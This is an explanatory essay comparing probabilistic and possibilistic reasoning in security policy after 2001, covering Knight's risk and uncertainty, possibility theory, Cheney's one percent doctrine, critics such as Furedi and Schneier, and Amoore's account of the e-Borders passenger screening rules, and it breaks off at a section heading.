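# From probability to possibility in security decisions and in warnings of AI catastrophe

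## What is the difference between acting on a probability and acting on a possibility?

Governments, insurers and companies often have to decide whether to act against a harm that has not happened yet. They act on a probability when they estimate how likely the harm is, as a number from 0 to 1, and compare the cost of acting with the loss they expect to avoid. If they act only because present knowledge does not exclude the harm, whatever its likelihood, they are acting on a possibility. Climate scientists use "possibility" in much the same sense, for outcomes that they can neither rule out nor give a reliable probability.

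Several scholars argue that security policy has moved from likelihood towards possibility since the attacks of September 11, 2001. The best known of them, the political geographer Louise Amoore, argues that border and security authorities increasingly act on harms they can imagine, or infer from data, and care less about how probable those harms are. A related question has come up about artificial intelligence, where researchers and company heads state a personal probability, informally called p(doom), that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It is often unclear whether anyone uses this number in a calculation.

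Both disputes depend on a handful of concepts from probability theory and economics, which people tend to use loosely.

### Probability as frequency and as degree of belief

The mathematics of probability rests on three rules, which the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov set down in 1933. No probability is below 0. The probability that at least one of the possible outcomes occurs is 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Each face of a fair die has a probability of 1/6, for example, so the probability of rolling an even number is 3/6. The rules let us calculate some probabilities from others, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that the only starting values they provide are 1 for what is certain and 0 for what is impossible. Other starting probabilities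 have to come from elsewhere, and there are two main views of what they mean.

On the frequency view, a probability is the share of cases in which an event occurs. If 20 out of 10,000 houses in a district burn down in a year, the probability of a fire is 0.002. This works well for houses but badly for events that happen only once. A fair coin tossed once lands heads with a frequency of either 0 or 1, and nobody can rerun the 2020 presidential election. The probability also depends on which group is counted. A man who wants to know his chance of living to 80 may be a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and the share who reach 80 will probably differ among men, non-smokers and philosophy professors. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, accepted the consequence and held that "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person. A border officer assessing a single traveller has the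 same problem.

On the other view, a probability is one person's degree of belief, which need not come from counted cases. This is called a subjective probability. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring it by betting. If you regard 1 unit as the fair price for a ticket that pays 100 units if an event happens and nothing otherwise, your probability for the event is 1 in 100.

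Degrees of belief still have to be consistent with one another. Suppose two events exclude each other, and you give one of them 0.2, the other 0.3, and "one or the other" only 0.4. Somebody can then buy from you, for 0.4, a bet that pays 1 if either event happens, and sell you separate bets on the two events, each also paying 1, for 0.5 in all. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and you lose 0.1. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and they use it to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability. This requirement is fairly weak, because one person can put an event at 1 in 1,000 and another can put it at 9 in 10, and both can be consistent. Some philosophers therefore add further requirements, for instance that degrees of belief should match known frequencies where there are any.

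Measuring probability by bets is also difficult when the event is a catastrophe. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in the United Kingdom placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, when the money would have been worthless to him. The usual solution is to ask what price a person regards as fair for a bet, without requiring anyone to place it. A subjective probability of human extinction can therefore make sense, but there is no series of past human extinctions to compare it with.

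### Knight on risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. With a perfect die, one can calculate the chances beforehand, and it would be ridiculous to throw it a few hundred thousand times to find out. With fires, one has to collect statistics, because reasoning from first principles can't give the share of buildings that will burn. A manufacturer deciding whether to extend his factory works out what he can, but in the end he has to rely on an estimate, because there are too few similar cases to tabulate.

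Knight reserved the word "risk" for what one can measure, by calculation or from statistics, and "uncertainty" for what one cannot, though ordinary speech calls both "risk". The difference depends on whether one can form a group of similar cases. Champagne makers lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting, so the loss becomes a fixed cost. Fire insurance does the same for building owners by pooling many owners. A manufacturer making a unique decision has no similar cases to pool. Knight noticed that such a manufacturer will still estimate how likely his own judgment is to be right, and that this estimate has the form of a probability because it is a fraction between 0 and 1. Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat such a fraction as an objective probability. He also thought the boundary between risk and uncertainty was a matter of degree, with every gradation between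 a very uniform group of cases and a unique act of judgment.

Knight thought likelihood could still guide a decision when there are no counted cases. He wrote that for someone facing a single case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, because the person expresses his opinion as a ratio of successes to trials and feels about it as he would about any other odds. But he added that hardly any case is really isolated, because errors of judgment partly cancel over many decisions. He also thought the size of the stakes, and how often stakes of that size will recur in a lifetime, should count alongside the odds. An intelligent person might treat a decision as absolutely isolated only if his whole fortune or his life depended on it.

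In security, then, lacking statistics is different from ignoring likelihood. An intelligence analyst with no series of past attacks to count may still judge one plot ten times as likely as another and assign her staff accordingly. She works under uncertainty in Knight's sense, but she reasons with probabilities. Possibilistic reasoning means deciding based on what could happen, with little or no weight on how likely it is, and people can do this even when they have excellent statistics.

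### Two threats and two rankings

Acting on a probability and acting on a possibility can lead to very different decisions. Suppose threat A has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a loss of 100, and threat B has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a loss of 100,000. The expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, is 1 for threat A and 0.1 for threat B.

| | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
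|---|---|---|---|
| Threat A | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Threat B | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 |

A's expected loss is ten times B's, so A comes first by that measure. Under worst-case thinking, which means choosing an action by the gravest outcome one can imagine, B comes first because 100,000 is more than 100 and the probabilities are ignored. If two officials had the same figures and money for only one precaution, the one using expected loss would spend it on A and the one using worst-case thinking would spend it on B.

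If B's probability changes but its size doesn't, the ranking by expected loss can change. The two expected losses are equal when B's probability is 1 in 100,000, and B ranks first when its probability is higher. At 1 in a billion, the expected loss from B is 0.0001, and an official who goes by expected loss would spend almost nothing on it. The worst-case ranking is the same in all of these cases.

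Someone who puts B first may still have taken the odds into account. Suppose the losses are sums of money and a firm has reserves of 50,000, so that it would survive A but B would ruin it. Decision theorists replace sums of money with utilities, numbers for how good or bad an outcome is for the person who decides, and average them using the probabilities as weights. If the firm regards ruin as twenty times as bad as the sum alone suggests, the weighted loss is 2 for B and 1 for A, so an ordinary calculation puts B first. An outsider who saw only the ranking could not tell this firm from one that had looked only at the worst case.

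### Three uses of "possibilistic"

Writers on risk use "possibilistic" in at least three senses, and an argument about one often does not apply to the others.

One meaning of possibilistic thinking is attention to what could go wrong. In *Possibilistic thinking*, the sociologist Lee Clarke recommends it as a complement to probability, because large disasters do not form a pattern from which to estimate their likelihood. He wants to give consequences more attention without ignoring likelihood, so much of what he recommends would be compatible with weighing odds. The sociologist Frank Furedi uses the word as a criticism, for a shift away from weighing odds. His *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* describes a culture that regards future dangers as unknowable and dramatises them.

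When scholars apply the word "possibility" to the practices that Amoore describes, they mean acting on inferred associations. An authority links scattered data about a traveller, such as a route, a companion and a payment method, and acts on the combination.

The remaining sense comes from mathematics and computer science, where possibility theory is a formal system. The security writers do not use it, and when they call a decision possibilistic they do not mean that anybody has computed a degree of possibility. The theory is useful here mainly as a comparison, because it makes explicit what one can and cannot conclude from the statement that something is possible.

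### Possibility with rules

The economist G. L. S. Shackle had already worked with degrees of "potential surprise" when Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist at Berkeley, came to graded possibility by another route, through vague words such as "young". *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility* (Zadeh, 1978) illustrates the idea with the number of eggs Hans eats for breakfast. The possibility of a number is how easily Hans can eat that many. It is 1 for anything from one to four eggs, then falls in steps to 0.2 for eight. The probability is how likely he is to eat that many, which is 0.8 for two eggs, 0.1 each for one and three, and 0 for more. Three eggs are therefore fully possible but rather improbable. Probabilities must add up to 1, but possibilities need not, and in this example they add up to 6.

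The example of Hans's breakfast uses "possible" to mean what a person is able to do. *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions* (Dubois and Prade, 2015) distinguishes this from a second sense, in which something is possible if it is consistent with what one knows. The second sense is the relevant one for threats. An analyst gives each scenario a number from 0, if her knowledge rules it out, to 1, if nothing she knows counts against it. If the list of scenarios is complete, at least one must get a 1, because one of them has to be true.

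The possibility of "X or Y" is the larger of the possibility of X and the possibility of Y, whereas the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add. Every event also has a necessity, which is 1 minus the possibility that it does not occur. Necessity measures how strongly one's knowledge implies that the event occurs.

Suppose a bag left in a railway station is forgotten luggage, a hoax or a bomb. The figures below are invented.

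| What the bag is | Possibility | Necessity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten luggage | 1 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| A hoax | 0.6 | 0 | 0.049 |
| A bomb | 0.3 | 0 | 0.001 |
| A hoax or a bomb | 0.6 | 0 | 0.05 |

The two rules differ in the last row, where the probability of "a hoax or a bomb" is the sum of 0.049 and 0.001, or 0.05, while its possibility is the larger of 0.6 and 0.3, or 0.6. The necessity of forgotten luggage is 1 minus this possibility, or 0.4, so the analyst has some positive grounds for thinking the bag harmless. The necessity of a bomb is 0 because forgotten luggage, one of the alternatives to a bomb, is fully possible. In every row the probability lies between the necessity and the possibility. Dubois and Prade give this as a general link between the two theories, saying that what is certain should be probable and what is probable should be possible.

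Under the rule for "or", adding scenarios that are no more possible than those already on the list does not raise the overall possibility. If the analyst thinks of three kinds of bomb and gives each a possibility of 0.3, the possibility of a bomb is still 0.3.

The formal theory also has a simple way to express ignorance. An analyst who knows nothing about the bag gives all three scenarios a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0. With probabilities, she might follow the principle of indifference and give each scenario 1/3. But this commits her to a 2/3 chance that the bag is something other than forgotten luggage, even though she knows nothing about it. If she then divides "bomb" into two types and applies the principle again, the probability of a bomb rises from 1/3 to 1/2 without any new evidence, while its possibility stays at 1.

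Possibility and probability also differ in how certainty carries through a chain of inferences. In possibilistic logic, which Dubois and Prade review in their later survey *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*, a conclusion is as certain as its weakest premise. Suppose an investigator starts from one fact and applies four "if this, then that" rules in a row. If all five premises have a necessity of at least 0.8, so does the conclusion. If she knows only that each premise has a probability of at least 0.8, the guaranteed probability of the conclusion drops by 0.2 with every rule, from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and finally 0. A long chain of fairly probable steps can therefore guarantee nothing, unless she knows more about how the steps depend on one another. The possibilistic guarantee is stronger, but a necessity of 0.8 is harder to establish than a probability of 0.8.

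The meaning of a possibility of 0.3 depends on the version of possibility theory. In the qualitative version, the numbers only rank events. They show that a bomb is less possible than a hoax, and any other numbers in the same order would do, so multiplying 0.3 by a loss makes no sense. In the quantitative version, possibility is an upper limit on probability and necessity is a lower limit. If a bomb would cause a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is between 0 and 300. That range doesn't overstate what is known, but it gives an official with a budget little guidance on spending.

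By contrast, people who justify a precaution by calling an attack possible usually claim only that its possibility is above 0. They seldom add that the absence of an attack may also be fully possible.

### A test for whether likelihood matters

People's words are a poor guide to whether they are acting on a probability or a possibility. An official may quote a probability that has no effect on what he does, while another speaks only of what "could happen" but spends most of her budget on the likelier threats. A better test is whether the decision would change if the threat became much more or less likely and the imagined harm stayed the same.

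The official who ranks by expected loss would answer yes. He spends on A, but would switch to B if its probability rose to 1 in 1,000 and would ignore B if it fell to 1 in a billion. Anyone who answers yes is calculating, in the sense that likelihood affects the decision, even if the calculation is crude or the probability is one person's guess.

Nobody can rerun a government decision with a different number in it, so the evidence that the decision depended on a probability has to be indirect. That evidence can be a written rule with a probability threshold, an authority lowering its spending after a new estimate, or an authority treating two equally grave threats differently because one is more likely.

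If a different probability would not have changed the decision, further inquiry is needed, because there are three possible explanations. The precaution may cost so little that the odds hardly matter. A lock that costs 0.001 and stops threat B altogether is worth buying at any probability above 1 in 100 million, so a sensible buyer who weighed the odds would buy it at 1 in a million and at 1 in 10 million. Someone else may also have weighed the odds earlier. A head teacher installs fire doors because the law requires them, whatever the chance of a fire in her building, but the lawmakers may have looked at fire statistics for all schools. Or the people in charge may have acted on the bare possibility of the harm. To tell these explanations apart, one has to find out what the precaution cost, who made the rule and on what figures, and whether any probability would have been low enough for the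 people in charge to leave the threat alone.

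## Did security policy stop weighing likelihoods after 2001?

Most of the evidence that security policy stopped weighing likelihoods comes from statements by US officials between the September 11, 2001 attacks and the March 2003 invasion of Iraq. They defended action against dangers they could not prove, and Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly proposed a rule for such cases, the one percent doctrine. Critics saw these statements as part of a wider change in how Western societies handle risk. But security officials in the United States and Europe kept estimating likelihoods during those years, and some of those estimates affected their spending.

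### Unknown unknowns and the smoking gun

At a press briefing on February 12, 2002, reporters asked Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld about the lack of evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. He replied that there are things we know, things we know we don't know, and "unknown unknowns", which we don't know we don't know. He also said that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Wardman and Mythen (2016), in *Risk Communication*, include a line that most writers leave out, in which he says that the unknown unknowns tend to be the difficult ones.

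Nobody can put a probability on an unknown unknown, because nobody has thought of it. But a link between Iraq and terrorists was a known unknown, since reporters were asking about it, and one can estimate how likely such a link is. Finding no evidence should lower that estimate by an amount that depends on how good the search was. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a link, and that a thorough search would find it 80 percent of the time if it existed and would never raise a false alarm. In 100 such cases, the search would miss a real link in 10, and there would be no link in 50. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a link therefore falls to 10 in 60, or about 17 percent. With a poor search that would find the link only 10 percent of the time, it falls to 47 percent. On these assumptions, finding nothing never makes the link more likely, so Rumsfeld's remark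 is a fair warning about poor searches but is mistaken when the search is good.

The White House set out its general doctrine in the National Security Strategy of September 2002. The introduction promised action against emerging threats "before they are fully formed". A later passage, quoted in Brookings' *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy*, argues that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction" and defends anticipatory action even when the time and place of an attack are uncertain. Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* explains that international law had long accepted preemption, meaning force against an attack that is about to happen. The strategy extended the term to preventive war, in which a state uses force to stop a danger from growing, without evidence of an imminent attack.

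The passage does not define a "greater" threat. The term could mean a threat with a larger expected loss, which would make the sentence ordinary risk analysis, or one that would do more damage, regardless of its likelihood. Uncertainty about time and place is compatible with either reading, because a fire insurer can know the rate of fires quite well without knowing which house will burn or when. The introduction also promised to use "the best intelligence" and to proceed "with deliberation", which suggests that evidence was still supposed to count.

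In October 2002, Bush said in his *Address to the Nation on Iraq From Cincinnati, Ohio* that the country could not wait for "the smoking gun, that could come in the form of a mushroom cloud". Frank Furedi quotes this sentence as an example of worst-case thinking, but he leaves out its opening words, "Facing clear evidence of peril". Much of the speech presents what Bush regarded as evidence, including satellite photographs of rebuilt facilities, attempts to buy aluminum tubes for enriching uranium, information from a defector, and Iraq's earlier use of chemical weapons. Bush also compared his options and called waiting "the riskiest of all".

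Other parts of the speech fit Furedi's reading better. Bush gave no probability, and he admitted that nobody knew exactly how close Iraq was to a nuclear weapon. He said that Iraq "could decide on any given day" to hand a weapon to terrorists, which is a statement about possibility only, and that there was "every reason to assume the worst". After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear program. Bush was badly wrong about the facts, but that doesn't show he ignored likelihood, because he may have weighed it and greatly overestimated it.

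### The arithmetic of the one percent doctrine

Cheney's rule is the clearest case of a probability that is stated but not used in any calculation. The journalist Ron Suskind reported the rule in his book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001, intelligence officials told Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden in Kandahar a few weeks before the September attacks. In the next passage, which Suskind read out in the PBS NewsHour interview *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney says that even a 1 percent chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda to get the bomb calls for the same response as "a certainty", and adds, "It's not about our analysis". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Suskind writes that Cheney would apply the same reasoning to Saddam Hussein.

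Suppose an attack would cause a loss of 1,000. If the attack is sure to happen, its expected loss is also 1,000, so treating a less likely attack as certain gives it too much weight.

| Probability of the attack | Expected loss | Loss if treated as certain | Weight multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 2 |

At 1 percent, the doctrine multiplies the threat's weight by 100. The third column is the same in every row, so raising the probability above 1 percent doesn't change the size of the response.

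The doctrine makes no difference to decisions about inexpensive precautions. To remove a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000, an official who goes by expected loss will spend up to 10, while one who follows the doctrine will spend up to 1,000. Both would spend 5 on finding out what the scientists were doing. Only the second would choose a precaution that costs 500, such as a war. The doctrine could therefore lead to quite sensible steps in response to the meeting in Kandahar, but it is much harder to defend when the response is an invasion.

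Wardman and Mythen treat the doctrine as acting on the mere possibility of disaster. Taken literally, it is slightly stricter, because it excludes a chance of 1 in 10,000. But applying a 1 percent threshold requires estimates careful enough to distinguish 1 percent from a tenth of 1 percent, and Cheney had just said that analysis was irrelevant. In another interview, The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, Suskind describes the standard in practice as "mere suspicion".

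No government could follow the doctrine consistently. If it faced 100 separate threats, each with a 1 percent chance of coming true, it would have to prepare for 100 attacks when it should expect one. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), a comment on Suskind's book, reports his view that the Bush administration obviously did not treat every 1 percent threat as certain. It interprets the doctrine as a justification for ignoring unwanted analysis. Nearly anything has a 1 percent chance of happening, so officials could act whenever they liked and had no reason to study the matter first. On this reading, the 1 percent figure served as a possibilistic license, meaning a stated danger that authorizes an action that would be the same even if the danger were much more or less likely.

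### Furedi and the millennium bug

Furedi thinks these officials were following a much broader trend. In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), he warns against blaming a small circle around Bush, because campaigners on public health, child safety and global warming reason in the same way.

Furedi begins with a change in attitudes to knowledge. People have always feared the unknown, but at times they have also found it exciting and tried to learn more, as in the age of exploration or the early years of space travel. Furedi says that many academics and officials now regard future dangers as unknowable and believe that more research would not help. Some go further and treat knowledge as a source of danger, because science produces technologies whose effects nobody can foresee.

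If the dangers are unknowable, nobody can calculate their probabilities, so people ask what could possibly go wrong, and the answer can always be "everything". Furedi thinks that people then start to treat what could happen as likely to happen. Waiting for evidence begins to look reckless because the catastrophe may arrive first, so the lack of evidence no longer counts against acting. He finds this reasoning in environmental policy as well as in the war on terror. Bush warned that if America waited for threats to materialize, it would have waited too long. Margot Wallström, the EU's environment commissioner, said that someone who smells smoke doesn't wait until the house is burning down. Furedi concludes that worst-case policies make societies feel defenseless, which gives terrorists much of what they want before they have done anything.

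Furedi's longest example is the millennium bug. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and experts warned that on January 1, 2000 they would behave as if it were 1900. The research firm Gartner predicted that 30 percent of companies worldwide would have some critical software failure, and Lloyd's of London announced that it would not insure ships without a certificate that their systems were ready. The Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni spoke of a possible famine in the United States, and a Pentagon consultant said that social collapse on the scale of Rwanda or Bosnia could not be ruled out. Furedi puts the total spending at hundreds of billions of dollars, and says that it mainly turned a technical problem into an apocalyptic threat.

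Furedi's example of the millennium bug is weaker than he makes it. The new year passed quietly, perhaps because programmers had repaired the software, and he doesn't compare countries or firms that spent heavily with others that spent little. A date stored in two digits was also a known fault that engineers could look for, so it was a poor example of an unknown unknown, even if experts at the time called it one. Consultants also often quoted probabilities and percentages. The alarm peaked in 1999, two years before the attacks that supposedly caused the shift from probability to possibility.

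Furedi's other evidence consists mostly of speeches, reports and strategy documents, which show more about how people justified decisions than about how they made them. He concedes that risk assessment still plays an important role in policy. Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, relied on expert assessments of terrorism as well as on his intuitions, according to a study by David Runciman that Furedi cites. Furedi claims that risk assessment competes with possibilistic thinking and that possibilistic thinking tends to prevail. To establish that, he would need a set of decisions for which the two approaches led to different conclusions, and he doesn't provide one.

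### Arguments over the worst case

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, makes four objections to worst-case thinking, which he describes as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He objects that it looks at only half of the costs and benefits, and that it expects anyone who proposes something to prove that a disaster is impossible, which nobody can do. He also argues that it can support any position or its opposite, and that it rewards ignorance, because the less we know, the more we can imagine.

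The third objection is the most damaging to the one percent doctrine, because it shows that the doctrine can require opposite actions. Schneier points out that if the United States didn't invade Iraq, Saddam Hussein might have nuclear weapons and use them, and if it did invade, it might destabilize the Middle East and cause widespread violence. Both outcomes surely had at least a 1 percent chance, so an official who treated both as certain would have to invade and also stay out. Volcanic ash raised the same problem for European airspace in the spring of 2010. Planes might crash if they flew, and patients might die if grounding the planes delayed donated organs. An official can choose only by asking how likely each outcome is, or by preferring one fear to the other for some unstated reason. Schneier suspects the second, and calls worst-case thinking "a cheap trick to justify what you already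 believe".

He also claims that society has lost the ability to calculate probabilities and has rejected probabilistic thinking. He offers little evidence for this beyond airport security and a quotation from Furedi, so his essay adds little to the case that a shift took place.

The sociologist Lee Clarke, by contrast, recommends possibilistic thinking. In an extract from his book *Worst Cases*, reproduced in the blog post *Probability/Possibility* (2005), he says that real disasters have no "average events". The average height of 1,000 people is a good guide to the height of the next person, but an average over earthquakes, reactor accidents and terrorist attacks is very little help in predicting the next disaster, because a few extreme events account for most of the harm. Clarke adds that probabilities make the future look safe, since almost any particular large event is unlikely.

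The blog post argues for this on the grounds that each rare event may be too unlikely to worry about, while the chance that at least one happens is high. If each of the 100 independent threats has a 1 percent chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. A government that dismissed each of them separately would probably face a threat it had not prepared for. This is a good reason to keep general reserves, such as hospital beds and trained rescue workers, that help in many kinds of disaster. But the argument follows from the ordinary rules of probability and does not justify treating each threat as certain.

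Clarke's examples also depend on likelihood. In University of Chicago Press' *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he says that airline passengers know both that a crash is very unlikely and what happens to people in one, and that it is reasonable to keep both in mind. He also mentions life insurance, which people buy although they will probably not die today. Insurers price these policies using death rates, so the buyer and the seller both rely on probabilities. He calls the disaster of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, "predictable and predicted", and says that engineers knew how to prevent the flooding. Officials in New Orleans would have done better had they taken the existing forecasts seriously.

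Clarke and Schneier disagree less than their titles suggest. According to a chapter summary of Clarke's *Worst Cases* (2005), we do need probabilistic thinking but shouldn't concentrate on it so much that we forget the possibilities. Another chapter covers how to tell a good "what if" from a bad one. Schneier's objections apply to people who imagine a disaster and stop there. They still differ over which mistake is more common. Clarke worries about officials who use low probabilities to reassure the public, and Schneier about officials who use frightening stories to get their way, though one government can have both.

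### Formulas, registers and break-even points

In the years when Cheney's rule was supposedly guiding policy, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted a formula for risk based on threat (the probability of an attempted attack), vulnerability (the probability that the attempt succeeds) and consequence (the loss if it does). In the simplest version, risk is the product of the three. If an attempt on a bridge has a probability of 0.01, would succeed half the time and would cause a loss of 1,000, the risk is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 5. This is an expected loss, because multiplying the first two terms gives the probability of a successful attack.

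The department used a version of the formula to divide grants among states and cities. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2008 that every state and urban area had received the same vulnerability score, 1.0, so vulnerability could not affect who got the money. Threat did vary from place to place, but it made up only 20 percent of the score. Because a different likelihood would still have changed the grants, the method counts as a calculation, though consequences dominated the result.

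In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a review of the Department of Homeland Security's risk analysis. It judged the methods for natural disasters to be sound and those for terrorism to be inadequate as a basis for decisions. One of its reasons was that threat, vulnerability and consequences depend on each other when the danger comes from an intelligent opponent. If a city halves the vulnerability of its airport, the department's formula, which multiplies the three terms, halves the risk there. But attackers may notice and choose the railway station instead, which raises the threat there. Hurricanes do not respond to flood walls in this way. The review therefore shows that the department was still trying to weigh likelihoods, but was doing so rather badly for terrorism.

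John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, avoided the need for a reliable estimate by turning the question around. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) they asked how many attacks there would have to be for the additional spending on homeland security since 2001 to pay for itself. A measure breaks even when its yearly cost equals the number of attacks expected each year, times the loss from each, times the share of that loss the measure prevents. They put the additional spending at 75 billion dollars a year and assumed that it cut the risk by 45 percent. For attacks like the failed car bombing in Times Square in 2010, with a loss of 100 million dollars each, the result is

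75,000 million ÷ (100 million × 0.45) ≈ 1,667 attacks a year,

or more than four a day. If each attack cost 200 billion dollars, which is closer to the scale of September 11, the same sum gives about 0.83 a year, or one every 14 months. Since nothing like either rate had occurred, Mueller and Stewart concluded that the spending was excessive.

One can dispute their inputs. The spending may also have protected against floods and ordinary crime, and some people would pay more to avoid a terrorist attack than its financial cost suggests. A defender of the spending could also argue that the rate was low because the spending worked, but he would then have to believe that it foiled or deterred a very large number of attacks. The method is still useful because it requires him to state a number. The book nevertheless suggests that the government shifted away from weighing likelihoods. Two outside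 academics did this calculation because they thought officials were not doing it when they set the overall budget.

The British government publishes likelihoods for a range of threats in its National Risk Register. The 2025 edition sorts risks into five levels: below 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1 percent, 1 to 5 percent, 5 to 25 percent, and above 25 percent. The percentages cover the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and the next two years for terrorism and other deliberate acts. Analysts estimate the likelihood of a deliberate act from what attackers intend, what they can do, and how vulnerable the target is. These estimates rest more on judgment than on counted cases, and the broad bands reflect this.

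The register also uses worst cases. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst version that is still plausible, and then rank it by its estimated likelihood and damage. A threat with a 1 percent likelihood would fall on the border between the second and third levels of the likelihood scale, whereas Cheney's rule would move it to the top. Ministers don't necessarily spend according to this scale, but critics can compare the spending with a published figure.

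Similar mixtures appear in ordinary police and company work. In *Risk calculation and precautionary uncertainty*, Klima, Dorn and Vander Beken (2011) studied how security managers and law enforcement agencies in Belgium assess crime. They conducted eight pilot interviews (five in transport and three in hotels, restaurants and cafés), read nine police files, and talked to police and customs officers.

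Researchers found that the transport industry based its precautions against routine crime on calculations from past incidents. One company noticed that thieves often cut the fabric covers of its trailers with knives, so it changed to hard covers. Cameras were installed at highway parking places near the Dutch border, where cargo theft was high, and thefts there fell, although the thieves may have moved on. For rare events that could cripple a business, the industry used "what if" discussions and backups. Large transport companies preferred several smaller depots to a few big ones, so that if one became unusable for any reason, others could take over. One security manager had his colleagues imagine that the firm employed only criminals and work out what would follow.

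Klima and colleagues write that the newer, precautionary style has not replaced calculation, and that police, intelligence agencies and companies use both, depending on the problem. They often choose by common sense, using statistics for pilfering and discussing worst cases for a central computer system. Eight interviews are weak evidence, and a Belgian haulage firm faces different pressures from the White House just after an attack that killed 3,000 people. But the study is one of the few that starts from how people assess threats in their jobs, whereas Furedi and Schneier start from public statements.

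### How much of a shift

Klima and colleagues also accept that something changed, describing precaution as gaining ground "especially since 2001". In the United States, the clearest change was in what the government would publicly give as a sufficient reason for using force. Preventive force was older, as *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy* points out, but making it a formal doctrine was new. The argument for it also had precedents. Bush supported his remark about the smoking gun by quoting President Kennedy, who had said in October 1962 that a nation no longer had to wait for "the actual firing of weapons" to be in maximum peril. Environmental regulators had been acting before they had firm proof since the 1990s.

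It is therefore fair to say that American leaders shifted from probability to possibility in how they justified exceptional measures after 2001, above all the war in Iraq. But "shift" is too strong a word for security policy as a whole, because officials added worst-case reasoning to their older methods and continued to estimate likelihoods, sometimes poorly. This does not settle Amoore's narrower claim about the data systems that border authorities run every day, because that claim does not depend on what Rumsfeld or Cheney said.

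## How does a border system turn travel records into a reason to stop someone?

Amoore bases her claim about data systems mainly on e-Borders, a British programme for checking travellers before they enter or leave the country. *Data derivatives* (Amoore, 2011) describes the programme using interviews conducted in 2009 with officials, software designers and consultants in London and Brussels. *The Politics of Possibility: Risk and Security Beyond Probability* (Amoore, 2013) generalizes the claim. Other scholars still rely on it. For example, *Death by Data* (Fitzgerald, 2025) cites Amoore for the idea that "logics of possibility" guide states when they use data to decide whom to attack.

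### From the booking to the flag

Airlines send the authorities two sets of data. Advance passenger information consists of the name, passport number and flight details. The passenger name record is created when someone books and can hold up to 40 items, such as the method of payment and the choice of meal, although privacy laws in some countries remove a few of them. A name and passport number are enough to check someone against a watchlist of known suspects. The authorities want the longer record for the harder task of finding a dangerous person whom nobody has identified yet.

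A group that the designers call the "offline team" writes the rules for this search. It includes software designers and immigration, customs, police and counter-terrorism officers. They work through questions in quick succession, such as what age range to use for a route popular with drug couriers, whether to link seating patterns with a one-way ticket, and whether a risk score of 50 percent or more is useful at a particular time of day.

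The answers become association rules of the form "if these items occur together, then flag". Amoore wrote three examples as illustrations but does not quote an actual e-Borders rule.

| Items that occur together | Response |
|---|---|
| Past travel to Pakistan, a stay of over three months, and a third party who paid for the flight | Flag and detain |
| A ticket bought with cash, a certain meal choice and a certain flight route | Second search |
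| Two tickets on one credit card, with seats apart | Particular questions |

The software then compares passengers' records with the rules. If a record matches, a flag, a score or a color appears on a border guard's screen. One consultant told Amoore that the analysis behind it is complex, but a thousand border staff need the result in "a decisive format". The guard doesn't see the discussion about which items to link. The offline team later receives information about what happened to the people who matched and uses it to adjust the rules.

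IBM tested the system on selected routes in a pilot called Project Semaphore. After the London bombings of July 2005, Tony Blair asked for it to be extended to flights between Pakistan and London. According to Amoore, this added a new person of interest to the rules, "the British citizen of Pakistani origin".

Much of e-Borders never worked as planned. The Home Office hired Raytheon, a US defense company, in November 2007 and ended the contract in July 2010 because Raytheon had missed its milestones. The settlement cost £150 million and the legal fees another £35 million, according to the National Audit Office, which checks government spending. Its *E-borders and successor programmes* (2015) puts the total for e-Borders and its successors at £830 million between April 2006 and March 2015. The Home Office had planned to receive advance passport data on 95 percent of arrivals by the end of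 2010, but by September 2015 it was receiving data on an estimated 86 percent. When the National Audit Office reviewed the subject again, the pilot system, Semaphore, was 16 years old and had still not been replaced.

The companies that supplied the analytics kept working after Raytheon left, so at least some of the rules were in use. But Amoore's interviews mostly show how the people who built and sold the system thought it should work. She doesn't report how many travelers the rules flagged or how many of those flags were right.

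### Association without cause

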